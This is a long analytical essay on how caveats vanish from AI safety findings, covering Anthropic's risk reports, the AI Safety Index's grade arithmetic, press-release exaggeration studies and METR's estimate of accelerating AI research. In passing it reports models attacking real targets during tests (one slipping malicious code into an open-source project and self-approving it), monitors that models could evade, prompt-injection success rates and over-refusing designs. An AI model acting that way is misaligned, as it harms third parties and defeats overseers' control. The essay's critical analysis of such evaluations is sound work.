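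Haiku 5.5, a small model, did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one biology test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic reported this exception and explained that it didn't change the conclusion because Haiku 5.5 struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences and struggled with long, open-ended research.

The explanation is convincing if the model has to do the whole job, because its weakest skill then limits what it can achieve. It is less convincing if a human expert can do the design work and needs only the predictions. thezvi makes a similar point about Anthropic's weapons argument in general, that a model could help a group a great deal if it solves the one problem the group is stuck on. Anthropic's new wording of CB-2 gives less weight to such partial help, since a model that fills one gap doesn't replace an expert.

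The stronger model's result also has to be sound. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic concluded in February, mainly from a survey of 16 staff, that the risk of automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". Any weakness in that evidence also weakened the conclusion about the less capable models.

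A conclusion about one model can apply to another that has different safeguards. Opus 5.5 has broad filters that also limit some legitimate biology research, while Sonnet 5.5 has the narrower filters that Anthropic used for Opus 5. So the finding that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 may also apply to Sonnet 5.5, but an estimate of the risk that remains with Opus 5.5's filters on would not.

Anthropic justifies the narrower filters by estimating that Sonnet 5.5's ability to help develop new weapons is similar to or below that of Opus 5. But the Haiku 5.5 entry describes Haiku as "below" Opus 5 and "well below" Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that Sonnet 5.5 is stronger than Opus 5. This may just be loose wording, but the choice of filters depends on which model is stronger, so the two entries should have agreed.

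Lower capability does not imply lower risk when the danger comes from a model's behaviour. In the Haiku 5.5 entry, Anthropic states that a less capable model can still pose alignment risk. A less capable model can also be easier to hijack. In a test where attackers hid instructions in emails and web pages, they succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% of the time against Opus 5.5.

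In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) set conditions for extending its conclusion about sabotage to other models. Opus 4.1 qualified, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Haiku 4.5 was a small model, so being small was evidently not enough to qualify. A plain-English summary could state whether the company tested the model directly for the danger or based its conclusion on a comparison with another model, and name any test on which the supposedly weaker model did better.

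### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published this 186-page report on August 14, 2026. The company rates four dangers separately.

| Danger | Rating | Change since February | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model deliberately undermines the organisation it works in | Low | Up from "very low" | Incidents during cybersecurity tests |
| AI automates research and development | Low | Less confidence | The best tests no longer register improvement |
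| Someone makes a known chemical or biological weapon | Low but not negligible | February's "very low" corrected to "low" | Possible gaps like the one in the contractors' filters |
| Someone develops a new chemical or biological weapon | Low | Still "low" | "Substantial uncertainty" about the assessment |

The same word appears in all four rows, but the reasons for it and the confidence in it differ. Careful readers disagree about whether the rating for automated research has changed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says it stayed at "low", while METR gives the February conclusion as "very low". A column showing the previous rating would have resolved this.

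Anthropic raised the misalignment rating because the cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain, but it says its own arguments "likely still support" the old rating. So the new rating is partly a precaution, like the ASL-3 decision for Opus 4. The Next Web reported that an internal review of the draft called the change "genuinely contested inside the company".

Between July 25 and 28, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. It had removed the usual safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of the runs, models took 19 actions against real targets, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, then used a second account to approve its own change. Anthropic hadn't read the transcripts when it published the report.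 In its own testing, Anthropic had run one evaluation with unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three in which a model hacked real websites. thezvi notes that the company found out only through a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

To see why this affects the rating, it helps to know how Anthropic builds its argument. It considers three kinds of misalignment: the kind it already knows about, an unknown kind that would show up in many situations, and an unknown kind that would appear only in particular ones. For each, the expected catastrophic harm is

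chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

Anthropic can't measure most of these quantities, so it argues that they are small. Much of the argument depends on the claim that current models are bad at hiding harmful plans and actions. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. The incidents make the third quantity harder to trust, because if the company can miss models hacking real websites in its own tests, it may be preventing less harm than it thinks.

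thezvi accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts that it helps, since nobody knows how to fill in the numbers. He also finds a problem with the total. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment that somebody creates deliberately as "low". That is one component of the overall risk, so the overall risk can't be "very low", whatever the other arguments show. The objection seems right, although Anthropic has no strict definition of either term. thezvi himself leans towards "medium".

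Anthropic lists many limitations. The misalignment section covers only the risk from current models, including Model 2. The company may be wrong about how well models can hide what they are doing, and models' abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as they grow. Its monitors check only 0.2% of some internal traffic. They also miss some use in ways a sufficiently aware model could predict, and there are simple ways to switch them off.

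The monitors rely heavily on the models' written-out reasoning, and Anthropic found that it had accidentally let that reasoning influence the rewards in training. This affected an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, which would make the reasoning less useful as a warning.

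One criticism came from Anthropic's own model, Mythos 5. The company gave it access to internal documents and messages and asked it to check the misalignment section for omissions. Its review called the section largely faithful but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic agreed the criticism was fair and published the review with the report, but did not have time to address it in detail. A summary that gives only the rating would omit this caveat, which affects how far readers should trust the rating.

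According to thezvi, Anthropic puts the chance that a given group tries to develop a new weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall range he reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, matches what ten such groups would produce. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and thezvi thinks even the top is too low. A "low" risk can still be worth a great deal of money to reduce. Anthropic points out that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage.

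Hacking has no rating, even though hacking incidents led Anthropic to raise the misalignment rating. thezvi finds the omission odd but recognises the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify. The omission has already led to errors in at least one summary. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, announces in its title an increase in a cybersecurity rating that does not exist. The entry also states that Anthropic is withholding Model 2 because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity, but Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains with no intention of releasing.

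## What does a single safety score hide?

Anthropic's August report rates four dangers but gives no overall score. Other organisations do publish overall scores, which are much easier to repeat than a 186-page report. The Future of Life Institute, for example, gives AI companies letter grades, and no company has yet done better than C+. An aggregate score like this combines results on several tests, risks or practices into one number or letter.

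### How to build a total

Whoever builds an aggregate score has to choose the indicators (the things to measure), put them on a common scale, decide how much weight each one gets, and combine them. Most builders combine them with a weighted mean:

S = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each x is the score on one indicator, and each w is that indicator's weight. With equal weights, S is the ordinary average.

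In an average, a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another, and the weights determine how much. Suppose a magazine rates cars out of 10 on their engine, seats, airbags and brakes. Car A gets 9, 9, 9 and 1, while car B gets 7 for everything. Both average 7, even though car A is dangerous to drive. Giving the brakes half the total weight lowers car A's score to 5, but a middling score still doesn't show that the car can't stop.

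Other rules penalize a low rating more. The magazine could use the geometric mean, multiplying the four ratings and taking the fourth root, which gives car A 5.2 and car B still 7. The United Nations adopted this rule for its Human Development Index in 2010, so that a high income could no longer fully make up for poor health or schooling. The magazine could also report only the lowest rating, which is 1 for car A, but then a car with four 1s would get the same mark. Or it could print all four ratings without combining them. This kind of profile loses no information, but readers have to weigh the ratings themselves, and many won't.

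An average makes sense when the indicators are all meant to measure the same thing, like the questions in a maths exam. The average is then more reliable than any single indicator because chance errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent and similar in size, averaging n indicators divides the typical error by √n.

Good protection against hackers does nothing to stop a biological weapon, so a good score on one danger doesn't make up for a bad score on another, and the risks add up. If three dangers have a 1 in 10,000, a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 50 chance of causing a catastrophe this year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1 in 50, and nearly all of it comes from the third danger. The average of the three is about 1 in 150, which is only about a third of the actual risk.

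### The AI Safety Index, winter 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six domains. Eight outside experts read the evidence, mostly public documents and companies' survey answers, and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight.

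The table shows the results for the two highest-scoring companies, with those from the next edition alongside.

| Domain | Anthropic, winter 2025 | OpenAI, winter 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | B | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C+ | C- | B- | C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | C+ | B- | C+ |
| Existential safety | D | D | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | B- | C+ | B | C |
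| Information sharing | A- | B | B+ | B- |
| **Overall** | **C+ (2.67)** | **C+ (2.31)** | **C+ (2.66)** | **C (2.28)** |

Anthropic got a C+ overall in winter 2025. It did very well at sharing information and badly at existential safety, which covers preparations for extreme risks from future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Someone who heard only the overall grade would probably think the company was mediocre at everything. The total would have been the same if Anthropic had dropped from D to F on existential safety and risen from C+ to B+ on its safety framework.

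The letter grades also group companies oddly. OpenAI scored 0.36 below Anthropic but got the same overall grade. Google DeepMind scored 2.08, only 0.23 below OpenAI, but got a lower grade, a C.

Readers can't reproduce the totals from the domain letters. The institute counts an A- as 3.7, a B as 3.0, a B- as 2.7, a C+ as 2.3 and a D as 1.0, so Anthropic's average should be

(3.0 + 2.3 + 2.3 + 1.0 + 2.7 + 3.7) ÷ 6 = 2.50.

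The published figure is 2.67, and rounding probably explains the difference. Alibaba Cloud's overall score of 0.98 became a D-, even though a D is worth 1.0, so the institute seems to round overall scores down to the next letter. If it does the same with domain scores, each letter covers a range from its own value up to the next letter's. The actual scores would then be about 0.17 higher on average than the letter values, which matches the gap for Anthropic. The other seven companies' recomputed scores are also too low, by between 0.09 and 0.29, and the recomputation reverses fourth and fifth place, putting Z.ai ahead of xAI.

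The Future of Life Institute's online scorecard lists the values of A to F as 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 but omits the values for plus and minus, so people who use only the web page have less information for interpreting a score. On that scale, 2.67 is closer to a B than to a C.

Applying other rules to the same letters gives quite different pictures:

| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Other five companies |
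|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | 2.50 | 2.22 | 1.88 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| Mean with half the weight on existential safety | 1.90 | 1.73 | 1.53 | 0.49 to 0.57 |
| Geometric mean | 2.33 | 2.08 | 1.82 | 0 |
| Minimum | 1.0 (D) | 1.0 (D) | 1.0 (D) | 0 (F) |

Anthropic comes first, or ties for first, under every rule. The institute reports that Anthropic had the best score in every domain, so no set of weights could have put another company ahead of it. But its grade depends on the weights, and would fall to a C- for someone who thinks existential safety deserves half the weight.

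The geometric mean gives the other five companies a score of zero because each had an F for existential safety, which counts as zero in the multiplication. This is partly an accident of the scale, since a geometric mean requires a meaningful zero and school grades don't have one. If the institute had numbered its grades from 1 to 5 instead of from 0 to 4, an F would be worth 1 and all five companies would have scores above zero.

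The minimum barely ranks the companies, but it best matches the institute's main finding, that existential safety is the industry's "core structural failure". Readers could not have guessed that from grades of C+, C+ and C. At least one news story named the whole index after this weak domain. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, an article for Fortune and Tech Brew, wrote in the headline that companies had earned "some of the worst grades possible on an existential safety index", although existential safety makes up only one-sixth of the index.

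### The July 2026 edition

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) kept the same six domains and averaging method. It added the French company Mistral and two indicators under current harms, one for how companies respond to serious incidents and one for military use. Two experts left the panel and one joined, leaving seven. Anthropic came first again with 2.66, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32, a D+). Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, with scores 0.01 apart. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

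Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, and its score barely moved, from 2.67 to 2.66, but all six of its domain grades changed. Risk assessment fell from B to C+ and information sharing from A- to B+, while the other four rose by one step each. Readers who compared only the overall grades would miss these changes.

The rise in Anthropic's grade for its safety framework is hard to explain, because the same edition criticised the company for weakening its promise to pause development if its models became too dangerous. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on the retreat by Anthropic and three other companies. The newer framework may be better in other respects, since reviewers also called it the most detailed of any company's, or the new panel may grade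 differently. Outsiders can't check because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

OpenAI's total fell by 0.03 to 2.28, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C in the institute's tables. The institute's text still calls 2.28 a C+, which is what rounding to the nearest grade would give. One expert could cause a change this small. In the winter edition, as few as three experts could grade a domain, and if one of three marks a company down by a full letter, the overall score falls by 0.06. The institute prints its totals to two decimal places with no error range, so readers get no warning that a difference of 0.03 may not be real.

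The choice of indicators matters as much as the arithmetic. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether the company completed the institute's own survey. xAI completed it for the winter edition but not in July, and its grade in that domain fell from C to D. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until scientists agree it can be done safely. A reader who disagrees with the statement wouldn't count refusing to sign it as a fault.

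The score leaves out how well companies protect their models' weights from theft, because companies rarely publish enough for the institute to judge. The institute also can't check companies' claims independently, and it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't write about its practices. So every domain partly measures openness, even if its name refers to something else. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there.

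The index rates companies, which is easy to forget when choosing a product. Many of eWeek's readers buy software for businesses, and its *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns them that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

### Scores that measure something other than safety

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biologist Batalis (2026) suggests reading AI safety evaluations the way scientists read each other's papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Several well-known scores look different when read this way.

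The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, gives companies a mark out of 100 for what they disclose about their models, such as the data and computing power used in training. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. It would be wrong to report the fall as AI becoming less safe, because a company that openly describes a dangerous model could score higher than one that says nothing about a harmless model.

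Part of the fall in measured openness could come from changes in the indicators and the companies graded. For 2025 the researchers added new indicators, which may be harder to meet, and graded several companies for the first time, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Comparing only the companies and indicators that appear in both years would separate the effects of these changes from a real decline.

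Scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, can reflect a model's general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. Many followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company can therefore use tests like these to announce progress on safety when it has only built a more capable model.

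The result depended on the details of the test. Ren and colleagues looked at calibration, meaning whether a model that is 80% sure is right about 80% of the time. Scores from one common calibration measure followed general ability very closely, while scores from another hardly did. Scores on other safety tests, such as those for knowledge useful in making weapons, got worse as models became more capable. An average of all these benchmarks would mix improvements that came from greater general capability, real improvements in safety, and dangers that grow with capability. It could go up or down depending on how many benchmarks of each kind the builder included.

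Benchmarks whose scores rise with a model's general ability still have some value. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever the cause. But a better score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the company's safety work succeeded, and even weaker evidence about what a more capable model would do if somebody misused it.

AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, comes closer to measuring safety as ordinary users would understand it. In its first full version, from December 2024, a chatbot answers about 12,000 prompts that its maker hasn't seen, covering 12 kinds of hazard, and other AI models judge the answers. The overall grade runs from Poor to Excellent, and most of the scale is relative to a reference system made from smaller, openly available models. "Good" means that the chatbot gives between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable answers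 as the reference system, so a buyer who takes the word in its everyday sense won't realise that the chatbot did about as badly as the reference.

Only "Excellent" has a fixed standard: at most 0.1% of answers can be unacceptable, or 12 in 12,000. Suppose each hazard had 1,000 prompts and all 12 bad answers concerned the sexual exploitation of children. The failure rate for that hazard would be 1.2%, but the system could still be rated Excellent overall. MLCommons also publishes results for each hazard, so readers who look at them would see the higher rate.

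Anthropic uses its capability index in its safety conclusions, for example to compare Sonnet 5.5 (167.93) with Opus 5.5 (169.12), although the index measures how able a model is, not how safe. Such indexes usually estimate how difficult each test is and how able each model is, so that models can be compared even if they didn't all take the same tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes a similar index, set its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

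On the Transparency Hub, Anthropic reports the two index scores to two decimal places and gives no error range. It was more careful with a less important result on the same page. Haiku 5.5 refused one of 300 legitimate questions about elections (0.33%) and its predecessor refused none, and Anthropic described the difference as within the margin of error. The index scores help support a conclusion about AI that could automate research, so they also needed a note about the margin of error.

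### What "safer than its predecessor" means

Companies often reduce their results to a phrase instead of a number. In its November 2026 post *Building strong safety evaluations*, Anthropic explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model "scored better on a set of evals [evaluations] someone built". It adds that the claim is only as sound as those evaluations.

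By Anthropic's definition, "safer" is a comparison between two sets of test results, not a property of the model as "heavier" would be. A different set of tests could therefore reverse it. For example, Sonnet 5.5 beat Sonnet 5 on most of Anthropic's honesty tests, but not on the one that applied pressure.

The post also shows how a company can get a good score by measuring the wrong thing. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm. It would do very well on a test that counts refusals, but it would never direct anyone to help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model goes along with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

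Anthropic reported the two rates separately for coding requests. Haiku 5.5 refused more of the harmful requests than Haiku 4.5 and helped with more of the permitted ones (98.9%, up from 88.7%). The newer model is better on both counts, so combining the numbers would hide little. But a model that refused everything would score 100% on harmful requests and 0% on permitted ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as that of a model that helped with everything, so a customer would need the separate figures to tell the two apart.

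Anthropic also warns against relying on single-message tests, since people extract harmful information by escalating gradually. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful election requests when each came as a single message. It responded appropriately throughout 98% of longer conversations on claude.ai in which a simulated user kept trying.

Even a score from a single test can hide large differences. Haiku 5.5's overall attack success rate in the hidden-instructions test was 7.1%, but attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time when the model was coding, 4.0% when it was using software tools, and 24.4% when it was operating a computer through the screen. A business that wants the model to operate computers therefore faces more than three times the overall rate, while one that wants it for coding faces a rate close to zero.

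Adding more tests to an overall safety score doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that more sources of variation affect the result as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system and then to several AI agents working together, which she called "a mess." Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research said it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific settings tested. An overall score usually combines results from many settings, so this caveat applies to each of them.

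### The case for a single score

The best argument for aggregate scores is that people will form an overall impression anyway. Without a published total, they base it on whatever they read last or on the results the company chose to show them. An outside index with fixed indicators takes that choice away from the company. Its weights may be questionable, but they are public, so critics can change them and see how the result changes, as in the table of rules above.

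Totals also get attention. The Future of Life Institute lists the New York Times, the Financial Times, Nature and Reuters among the outlets that covered its winter edition. A minister or a shareholder can remember "No company did better than C+" and repeat it to a chief executive, but hardly anyone would repeat 54 grades, six for each of nine companies.

The Future of Life Institute says competition may reward profit over safety, so it uses its index to make companies' practices "visible and comparable" and create pressure in the other direction. There are some signs that this works. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both earned praise in winter 2025 for completing the survey, and Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks, though xAI later stopped answering the survey. But new laws were pushing companies the same way, and the institute itself connects the 2026 updates to legal deadlines in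 the EU and the United States. The index may well have influenced companies, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the law.

Even imperfect tests can rank models usefully. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that were prone to reasoning about what a test was looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests overstated how often they would misbehave. Yet models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use. If that holds more widely, a score can be a decent guide to which of two models is safer in that respect, even when it is a poor guide to how safe either one is.

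A single score is therefore enough for decisions where a mistake would do little harm and strengths can make up for weaknesses. A journalist can use one to decide which company to investigate, and a pension fund can use one to decide which companies to question. An engineer can look more closely whenever a new version scores worse than the last. A business can use a score to shortlist suppliers, provided it ignores small differences in score.

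A single safety score isn't enough when one danger could decide whether a model should be released or used. A government deciding whether a model is safe to release needs a separate conclusion about weapons that states the threshold and safeguards, and good marks for whistleblowing policy shouldn't affect that conclusion. A school choosing a chatbot for teenagers needs the results on self-harm and eating disorders, and a bank that lets a model operate its computers needs the results on hidden instructions.

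Someone who needs both a ranking and protection against one serious failure can set a minimum score for each area and average the scores of only the candidates that meet every minimum. The British driving test works roughly like this. A learner can pass with up to 15 minor faults but fails with one serious fault. If the AI Safety Index had required at least a C in every domain, no company would have passed in winter 2025 or July 2026.

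## At which steps between the laboratory and the headline do caveats disappear?

Calculating a single safety score removes the caveats immediately, but a finding in words can lose them later, as company staff, journalists and commentators each shorten what somebody else wrote. Health researchers have measured where this happens. Universities issue press releases about notable studies and journalists write from them, so anyone can compare the paper, the release and the news story.

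### Health press releases

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the original papers and 668 news stories. They looked for advice that went beyond the paper's, claims of causation when the study had found only a correlation, and conclusions about people drawn from animal research.

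| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories, if the release had it | News stories, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration was already in the press releases. About 70% of the stories with an unsupported causal claim came from a release that also made one, assuming an exaggerated release led to as many stories as an accurate one. Scientists approve these releases, so the researchers had let the claims through.

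A press officer might cut a caveat for fear that newspapers will ignore a cautious release. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) tested this on releases from scientific and medical journals in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*. Releases with caveats got no less coverage than the others, and the resulting stories were more likely to contain caveats. Exaggerated releases didn't get more coverage either. The journals exaggerated less than the universities had. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, an analysis of a German medical journal's news pages, gives the journals' rates of exaggeration as 23% for advice and 21% for causal claims.

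This doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated stories, because a scientist who oversells a result to the press office may also oversell it directly to a reporter. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, therefore ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases that UK press offices had not yet sent out. They reworded the headline and main claims in some releases to match the evidence, and in some they added a plain statement about whether the study could show cause and effect.

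Press officers could reject the edits, and many did, so the two groups of releases differed less than planned. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of the news stories from the group with reworded releases and 52% from the other group. When the researchers instead grouped the releases by their final wording, the gap was much wider, 60% against 32%, but that comparison was not randomized. The cautious releases again received no less coverage.

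News stories picked up caveats from press releases less often than they picked up accurate headlines. About 20% of stories included a caveat about causation when the release had one, and almost none did when it didn't. In the 2014 study, when a release made an unsupported causal claim, 81% of stories repeated it. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but stories seem much more likely to repeat an exaggeration than the caveat that would correct it.

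Publicity about the original study may have reduced unsupported causal claims in press releases. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study's comparison with releases from 2014 and 2015. A companion paper, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reports that the share of releases with such claims fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the original study had attracted wide attention. The confidence intervals overlap (16% to 45% and 6% to 25%). The fall in the news stories was too small to distinguish from chance, and stories still followed the releases closely.

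All of this is about health research at universities and journals. An AI company, by contrast, sells the product it describes. Its report can also be 300 pages long, so reporters on a deadline probably rely even more on the short version.

### AI systems that summarise research

Many people now ask a chatbot to summarise long documents, which adds another step. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 language models with the original scientific texts to check whether each summary made a broader claim. For example, "the drug reduced pain in this trial" might become "the drug reduces pain", a small change in wording that extends the claim to patients nobody studied.

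Most of the models broadened the claims in their summaries, even when the researchers told them to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people.

These models are old, and the rates could be very different for the assistants people use in late 2026. But in 2025 Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones. They suggested lowering the setting that controls how random a model's wording is, and testing models for this fault as developers test them for coding.

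It is easy to make a safety finding sound broader in the same way, because most of its limits are short phrases such as "on these tests", "with safeguards off" or "in English", and the sentence still reads well without them. The AI-written OECD entry dropped limits and also added a claim, announcing an increase in a cybersecurity rating that does not exist.

### METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled

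On November 5, 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The assessment is a good example for tracing where caveats disappear because METR stated them clearly and dozens of outlets reported on it within days.

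METR concluded that Anthropic is likely improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes this and the next sentence, where METR adds that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is easy to confuse with a narrower one. Scores on Anthropic's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval was calculated and covers only the index. The wider range is a judgement by METR's staff about how fast the models themselves are improving, which is what readers care about, and it is wider because the index could be misleading. Even thezvi, who quotes both ranges correctly, labels the wider one "CI" in his summary, although METR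 did not compute it as a confidence interval.

A task is well specified if a computer program or another language model can mark the result. The limit to such tasks matters because faster progress on automatic tests is not necessarily faster progress on work that somebody would accept. In March 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, its researchers looked at code that AI agents had written for a popular benchmark and that had passed its automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it.

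METR had to infer the cause of the speed-up. It was confident that the simplest explanation, faster growth in the computing power used for training, was wrong. It thought that AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the acceleration today, but that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, gives METR's estimate of AI's share as about 80% and notes that METR considers it very uncertain.

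METR also looked for shortages of computing power, data or research ideas that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next 12 months. It found no evidence of significant shortages, but it was not confident about this because its view had changed several times as new information came in.

*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on the website uncutnews.ch, includes METR's summary in German, with a list of reasons its estimate of AI's acceleration could be too high or too low. The estimate may be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on checkable tasks, or to reasons why Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, if more of the research becomes automated, or if the index understates what models can do in the real world.

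The point about slow early progress has a large effect on the result, because the estimate is a ratio:

acceleration = recent rate ÷ earlier rate

If the earlier rate was a third lower than the company's normal pace, a real acceleration of 1.33 times would look like a doubling. Outsiders have raised a similar problem with the recent rate. Rodriguez reports in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the philosopher Toby Ord argues the Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, which usually gives a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, he reads the scores as showing progress about 1.4 times as fast as before.

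The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores are only the part of the evidence that Anthropic did not redact, and not METR's main reason for its conclusion. That may be true, but readers can't check it, whereas they can check Ord's reading. His figure of 1.4 lies inside METR's wider range but outside the narrower interval for the index, so an article that printed only the narrower interval would make it look like an error.

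### What the news reports kept

Five of the six kinds of caveat apply to this assessment. The exception is safeguards, because METR measured speed rather than what a model does with its protections on or off.

The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". Several paragraphs later, it limits the claim to well-specified tasks. Near the end, the reporters say the report was "peppered with caveats" and explain that progress on messier tasks may not have sped up. This is careful work for a same-day story, but the story gives no range for the estimate, so readers can't tell that METR would also not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3.

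Two of the paraphrases changed the meaning of METR's caveats. Chan and Huamani write that the researchers found there were no bottlenecks, whereas METR said that it had seen no evidence of significant ones and wasn't confident. They also write that Anthropic may have "understated its previous progress", which sounds as though the company had reported its results too modestly, but the concern in METR's summary is that progress in those years really was unusually slow.

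News agencies' wording spreads widely. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) both use the AP's text, with the same opening. ETV Bharat also printed the full reply by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, also doesn't limit the claim to particular tasks in its first sentence, but it warns that the 80% figure is uncertain.

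The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* kept almost the opposite set of caveats from the AP. It printed the 1.9 figure with its confidence interval and METR's doubts about the bottlenecks, but didn't mention that the finding is about well-specified tasks. The caveats about the index and the bottlenecks survived because the newspaper quoted METR word for word, and METR had put them in the same sentence as the finding or in the next one. The limit to well-specified tasks was lost because it was in a conclusion that the newspaper paraphrased.

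The Indian Express also says that most of the acceleration "is due to AI", omitting METR's "likely". It reports that employees felt about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. The newspaper calls the polls behind this figure informal, but only Infobae adds that METR regarded them as very weak evidence. Staff had answered quickly on Slack, the company's chat system, and one person working faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

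Lack of space doesn't explain why caveats disappear. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) says in two sentences and 50 words that the models are improving faster "on certain tasks" and that about 80% of the acceleration "could be due to" AI. "Certain tasks" is vague, but it lets listeners know that the claim has a limit, which a much longer newspaper article left out.

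| Retelling | Scope: well-specified tasks only | Measurement: range given | Inference: AI's role is an estimate | Confidence: doubt about bottlenecks | Disclosure: redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and Huamani (AP) | Yes, below the opening | No | Yes | No | Yes |
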